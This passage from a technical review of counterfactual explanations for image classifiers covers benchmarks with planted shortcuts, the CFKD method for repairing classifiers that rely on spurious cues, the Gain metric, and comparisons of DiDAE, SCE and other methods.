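Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the head from different random starting weights. For film reviews with BERT, the success rate varied by 33 points between heads, while accuracy did not change at the reported precision. For one combination of image and text encoders, the success rate varied by 59 points and accuracy by two.

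Even this does not completely isolate the effect of the boundary's position. Doubling all of a head's weights and offsets doubles the length of each search step without moving its boundary, so the search may succeed more often within the step limit. Still, retraining only the last layer of a classifier may invalidate its old counterfactuals.

Distance to the boundary predicted whether the search would succeed much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the predictions further. Gemou and colleagues also distinguish supported flips, which end near real examples of the target class, from unsupported ones, which cross the boundary into a sparsely populated region. In one case, an ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped at a distance of 11.32 from the target examples. A search that also pulled its result towards those examples succeeded and ended at a distance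 of 6.06. The second search also used a different step size and search radius, so the added pull may not fully explain the better result.

Local support lets researchers compare a counterfactual with what the classifier has learned without generating noisy samples. They can encode the decoded picture with the classifier and measure its distance from real target-class images in the classifier's representation space. Researchers still need to look at the picture, because the altered photographs from Sabour and colleagues often had the same nearest neighbours in representation space as an entirely different image.

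### What a realistic picture is evidence of

The California Housing results show that a realistic counterfactual is not a reliable sign that the classifier has learned realistic features. REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally realistic for the ordinary networks and the joint energy models, with implausibility scores of 0.58 and 0.59, although the two kinds of model had learned very different things about the data. That realism came mainly from REVISE's VAE. ECCCo has no separate generator, and its implausibility fell from 1.94 for the ordinary networks to 0.69 for the joint energy models.

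Likewise, a lifelike portrait from a diffusion model shows that the generator can draw faces. It is evidence about the classifier only if someone tests the classifier on it, using the round-trip test and checks such as the non-adversarial rate.

Another useful check is to explain several classifiers with the same generator, as Cohen and colleagues did for chest X-rays. If a method produces the same convincing smile for a classifier that relies on the mouth and for one that relies on a watermark, the picture does not show which feature either classifier uses.

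## Tests in which the right answer is known

To compare explanations of a classifier that relies on the mouth with explanations of one that relies on a watermark, researchers need to know which classifier is which. They can plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the classifier has learned it. They then check whether the counterfactuals reveal the shortcut.

In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to the top left corner of every 8 and trained a classifier on the altered images. The classifier clearly relied on the square, because it recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s and labelled 77% of the other digits as 8s when every test image had the square. Counterfactuals that turned other digits into 8s added a square in the same corner, while three conventional explanation methods failed to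 reveal the square.

### Five datasets with known shortcuts

Much of the evidence for SCE and DiDAE comes from datasets with less obvious shortcuts.

| Dataset | What should decide the class | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling with a copyright tag | The mouth | Opacity of a tag in the bottom right corner |
| CelebA-Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
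| Camelyon17 | Tumour cells in a tissue sample | The hospital that supplied the sample |
| Fireboats and lifeboats | The type of boat | Jets of water |

The synthetic Square images vary only in the two brightness values and the position of the square, so researchers can measure exactly what a counterfactual changed. Networks readily learn the background shortcut because the background covers far more pixels than the square.

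All the portraits in the second dataset have a tag in the corner, but it is usually bolder on smiling faces. A heat map that highlights the corner can't show whether the classifier responded to a bold tag or a faint one, whereas a counterfactual can show the tag becoming bolder.

The blond-hair and hospital shortcuts are real correlations that researchers strengthen by choosing which images to keep. In their October 2026 paper, Bender, Kunz and colleagues made the shortcut agree with the label in 98% of the training images for Square and CelebA-Blond. For Camelyon17, the shortcut always agreed with the label, so the classifier could learn to recognise a hospital's staining instead of tumours.

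The fireboats needed more preparation because a classifier trained on all the available photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to repair. The researchers filtered the training photographs by water jet, as described earlier, which left 1,406. They did not filter the test photographs, which still included fireboats without jets.

### Confirming that the classifier uses the shortcut

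A classifier may ignore a planted shortcut, especially if the intended feature is easy to learn. One can check for this by dividing the test images into four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, and averaging the four accuracies. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 98% of images like those in the Square training set, but its average group accuracy would be 50%, because it would get every image right in two groups and every image wrong in the other two.

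In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) measured an average group accuracy of 51.1% for their Square classifier, so it relied almost entirely on the background. Their blond-hair classifier scored 72.7%, which suggests it used both hair colour and gender.

A more direct check is to change one property at a time. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* uses generated images of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs. Body colour and the shape of the animals' blocks also correlate with the class, but the background does not. The paper changes each property separately and records how often the classifier's prediction changes. It also reports R², the share of the variation in the classifier's score that a straight-line relationship with the property explains.

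| Property changed | Predictions that changed | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Body colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The number of changed predictions hardly distinguishes block shape from the irrelevant background, but R² does, because changing the background did not move the score in a consistent direction.

The researchers then asked people to judge which properties mattered. The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, whose representation can be turned back into an image exactly, so there was no separate decoder that could add false details. Participants who saw the counterfactuals gave 84.5% correct answers, compared with 80.8% for those who saw only a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the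 body-colour shortcut (82% against 59%), despite the confusion about the background described earlier.

### A hair-colour classifier that responded to eyes

Feghahati and colleagues also found a shortcut they had not planted. They trained a classifier on portraits of blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men, and it was 95% accurate. For each portrait, they searched a generative model's latent space for the nearest code at which the two hair colours were equally likely and the third class was less likely. Without the condition on the third class, searches often drifted towards an unrelated class.

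Their search also dealt with reconstruction error. If z₀ is the code for the original portrait x and D is the decoder, the classifier receives

D(z) + (x − D(z₀))

At z = z₀ this is exactly the original image, so reconstruction alone cannot change the decision.

The explanations mainly changed the eyes, not the hair. To test this, the researchers lightened the eyes of a dark-haired woman by hand, and the classifier's probability of "blonde" rose, as predicted. An earlier method without the extra condition had wrongly suggested darkening the eyes.

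The measurements by Feghahati and colleagues show that the eyes influenced the classifier, but do not establish their conclusion that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. In their plots, the probability of "dark-haired woman" stays above 90% and that of "blonde woman" below 10%, so the edit did not come close to reversing the classifier's decision. They would also have needed to change only the hair to find out whether the classifier ignored it.

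### Repairing a classifier with its own counterfactuals

If counterfactuals correctly reveal a shortcut, they should help to remove it. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed a repair method, CFKD, based on this idea in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. They were working on a model that finds and classifies follicles in images of rat ovaries, so that toxicologists don't have to count the follicles by hand. Biologists distinguish "growing" from "primordial" follicles by the layers of cells around the egg. Heat maps suggested that the model was not using these layers but did not show what it was using. Counterfactuals changed the size of the follicle.

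These counterfactuals are only indirect evidence about the original model, because they explained a second classifier, which the researchers had trained on cropped follicles to make the search easier. But size would be an effective shortcut. In the version of the dataset that Bender, Delzer and colleagues later published, 776 follicles are small and primordial, 459 large and growing, 155 large and primordial, and 117 small and growing. A rule based only on size would classify 82% of them correctly, although its average accuracy across the four groups would be only 50%.

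In its current form, CFKD works as follows:

1. For each training image x with label y, generate a counterfactual x′ that the classifier assigns to the other class.
2. Discard x′ if the classifier was already wrong about x, if its decision has not changed, or if x′ looks unlike the rest of the dataset.
3. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
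4. If it has, discard x′. If only the shortcut has changed, add x′ to the training data with the original label y.
5. Retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on balanced data.

Suppose a counterfactual turns a blond woman into a blond man and the classifier now predicts "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the picture is added to the training data with the label "blond".

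Such pictures weaken the shortcut by adding combinations of features that were rare in the training set. If a training set has 490 blond women, 490 dark-haired men, 10 blond men and 10 dark-haired women, gender predicts the hair-color label 98% of the time. If CFKD adds 200 blond men and 200 dark-haired women, that figure falls to 70%.

The 2023 version also kept counterfactuals in which the right feature had changed and gave them the new label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that these usually belong to groups that are already large. A classifier that relies on gender often changes its decision only when both gender and hair change, which produces another dark-haired man. An edit that changed only the hair would produce a useful picture of a dark-haired woman, but the current method discards that too.

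Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested CFKD with counterfactuals from SCE. The table lists average group accuracy before and after the repair, along with the best result from five other methods.

| Dataset | Before | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling with a copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| CelebA-Blond | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
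| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on four of the five datasets, although several of the other methods had labels showing which images contained the shortcut. It can also work when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because it creates them.

The choice of counterfactual method mattered too. ACE's counterfactuals worked almost as well as SCE's on the tagged portraits (79.4% against 79.6%) but brought no improvement on Square and Camelyon17.

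The *Reproducibility study* also found CFKD the most consistent of the repair methods it compared. But both of its authors had worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

### The teacher's part in the result

In most of these experiments, the teacher is an "oracle", a classifier trained on data without the planted shortcut. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but a developer who had such a classifier could use it instead of the network being tested. For a network already in use, the teacher would normally be a person who knows the subject.

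On Square, a human teacher and a program that checked whether the changes fell within the relevant part of the image also improved the classifier. A random teacher reduced the classifier's performance to chance. The improvement therefore depended on the teacher's judgements, not merely on having more images.

So a successful repair does not measure the explanations alone. Bender, Delzer and colleagues found that CFKD improved classifiers even when they had planted no correlation. They suggest that the teacher was correcting other, unknown shortcuts. Such corrections are useful in practice, but they mean that an improvement in accuracy may not come entirely from removing the planted shortcut.

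DiDAE makes each edit along a known direction, so a human teacher can save time by looking at a few examples and giving one verdict for all the counterfactuals made along that direction. In a single run on Square, this worked as well as an oracle that judged every picture. On CelebA-Blond, it removed 20.9% of the classifier's errors, compared with 32.7% for the oracle. The directions there were less clearly separated, so one verdict did not suit all the pictures.

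Without balanced test data, developers also need another way to tell whether a repair is working. Bender, Anders and colleagues proposed feedback accuracy, the share of new counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the right feature changed. In one experiment where the shortcut was always present, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on balanced data, while ordinary validation accuracy fell because the validation images contained the same shortcut.

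### Measuring the repair

A rise of two percentage points means more for a classifier that is 95% accurate than for one that is 60% accurate. Researchers therefore report Gain, the share of errors that the repair removes:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

For the fireboat classifier, average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. The original error was 4.5%, so Gain is 2.6 / 4.5, or about 58%. Most of the improvement was on images without a water jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On images with a jet, it rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%. We would expect this pattern if the repair had reduced the classifier's reliance on the jet.

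Bender, Kunz and colleagues repaired four classifiers after using verified flips to find the important directions.

| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the number 128 in an image | The number 713 | 74% | 87% | 48.7% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Natural surroundings | 57% | 64% | 16.3% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% | 58.4% |
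| Freight car or passenger car | Rail tracks | 96.4% | 97.2% | 21.6% |

In the number task, the correct number and the planted shortcut were the top two of about 1,000 directions, and none of the others produced a verified flip. The crocodile and lizard classifier was harder to repair. Its shortcut was the whole background, and even after the repair the classifier was right only 64% of the time.

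### DiDAE compared with SCE

The same October 2026 paper compares the Gain from different counterfactual methods when each supplies the pictures for one round of CFKD. The table gives the average and standard deviation over four runs, or a single result where the researchers ran a method only once.

| Method | Square | CelebA-Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 77.0% ± 2.2 | 35.5% ± 2.3 | 35.0% ± 10.0 |
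| SCE | 90.6% ± 1.0 | 23.4% (one run) | 22.2% (one run) |
| FastDiME | 66.3% ± 7.4 | 13.1% ± 3.2 | 15.3% ± 3.1 |
| DiME | 69.1% ± 3.5 | 16.0% (one run) | −3.9% (one run) |

SCE is clearly better on Square, where the two features occupy separate parts of the image. DiDAE does better on CelebA-Blond, although we don't know how much SCE's result would vary between runs. On Camelyon17, SCE's single result is only 1.3 standard deviations below DiDAE's average, which is weak evidence that DiDAE is better. The researchers did not repeat the slower methods on real images because each run took days to compute.

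These numbers should not be compared with Gains from other papers, even when the method and the kind of dataset are nominally the same. The new comparison gives DiME a Gain of 69.1% on Square, whereas Bender, Herrmann and colleagues reported 9.3% in 2025, and the results from Bender, Delzer and colleagues imply a Gain of zero.

### Useful but incomplete explanations

Gain has an advantage over the flip and transfer tests because a meaningless pattern should not lead a classifier to use the right feature. But an explanation can achieve a high Gain without fully describing what the classifier does.

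In the earlier experiments on SCE, removing the mechanism that makes counterfactuals for the same image differ destroyed most of their diversity on Square, but Gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. Without the sparsity mechanism, which SCE needed to show the main cue reliably, Gain was still 68.7%. In the October 2026 comparison, DiME reached a Gain of 69.1% even though it flipped both the classifier and the surrogate for only 8% of the Square images, counting its best attempt for each, so a few good counterfactuals can apparently be enough to correct a simple shortcut.

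Gain also measures only how well explanations expose a classifier's faults. If a classifier already relies on the right feature, faithful counterfactuals will change that feature, the teacher will discard them all, and Gain will be zero. The explanations may still be correct and useful to someone deciding whether to trust the classifier.

### Removing the direction instead

When a developer knows the direction v of a shortcut, a simpler repair seems to be subtracting the component along v from every representation and retraining the head, so that the classifier can no longer use v.

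Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared this projection with CFKD on classifiers that were linear heads on a frozen encoder. Each result comes from a single run.

| Repair | Square | CelebA-Blond |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting the direction out | 53.4% | 22.6% |
| CFKD with DiDAE's counterfactuals | 84.7% | 70.6% |

They attribute the difference to redundancy. An encoder may represent gender along several directions, so the classifier can still use the others after one is removed. Retraining on the counterfactuals gives the classifier examples in which gender changes and the label stays the same, which can reduce its reliance on gender wherever the encoder represents it.

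Projection can also remove useful information. In the earlier example, the direction for dark hair was (1, 0) and the direction for a beard was (0.6, 0.8). Removing the beard direction turns one unit of dark hair into (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so a fifth of the hair signal is lost. The *Reproducibility study* notes that this affects every image, including those without the shortcut.

CFKD's results in this table are better than DiDAE's usual results because these classifiers use the same representation that DiDAE edits. With the same random seed, separate ResNet-18 classifiers had Gains of 79.2% on Square and 32.7% on CelebA-Blond. Most networks that people want to explain are more like the ResNet-18 classifiers.

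### Rail tracks in an ordinary classifier

The classifier of freight and passenger cars is the most interesting case because nobody had planted a shortcut. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained a linear head on DINOv3 features of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then ranked the 6,144 directions of a public dictionary. Only four produced verified flips. Rail tracks and graffiti ranked second and third, behind the direction called "bin". Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that graffiti was a misleading cue for freight cars, but the rail tracks were a new finding.

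One round of CFKD on the tracks direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. That is a Gain of 21.6%, but the classifier had made very few errors to correct. Among the test photographs with tracks, it had misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Correcting one photograph in the group of 28 would raise the four-group average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement.

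The teacher was the paper's first author, who also had to decide what counted as a shortcut, which is less clear here than it was for the copyright tag. Many of the edited pictures show an empty track. If such a picture started as a photograph of a passenger car and the teacher marks the direction as a shortcut, CFKD may add the empty track to the training data with the incorrect label "passenger car". That might still weaken the classifier's reliance on tracks.

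The fireboat result is stronger evidence that the ranking works because the right answer was known in advance, but the test was also easier. The researchers used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the training photographs, then tested whether a search through the same dictionary would find that direction. This guaranteed that the shortcut would match a single entry. A natural shortcut may be spread over several directions or missing from the dictionary, and the generator may be unable to draw it.

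No one can calculate what share of the freight-car classifier's shortcuts the search found, because no one has a complete list of them. Feghahati and colleagues similarly warn about explanations that look right. Even if a counterfactual changes the hair when it should, the classifier may also respond to the eyes in a way that the search did not find.
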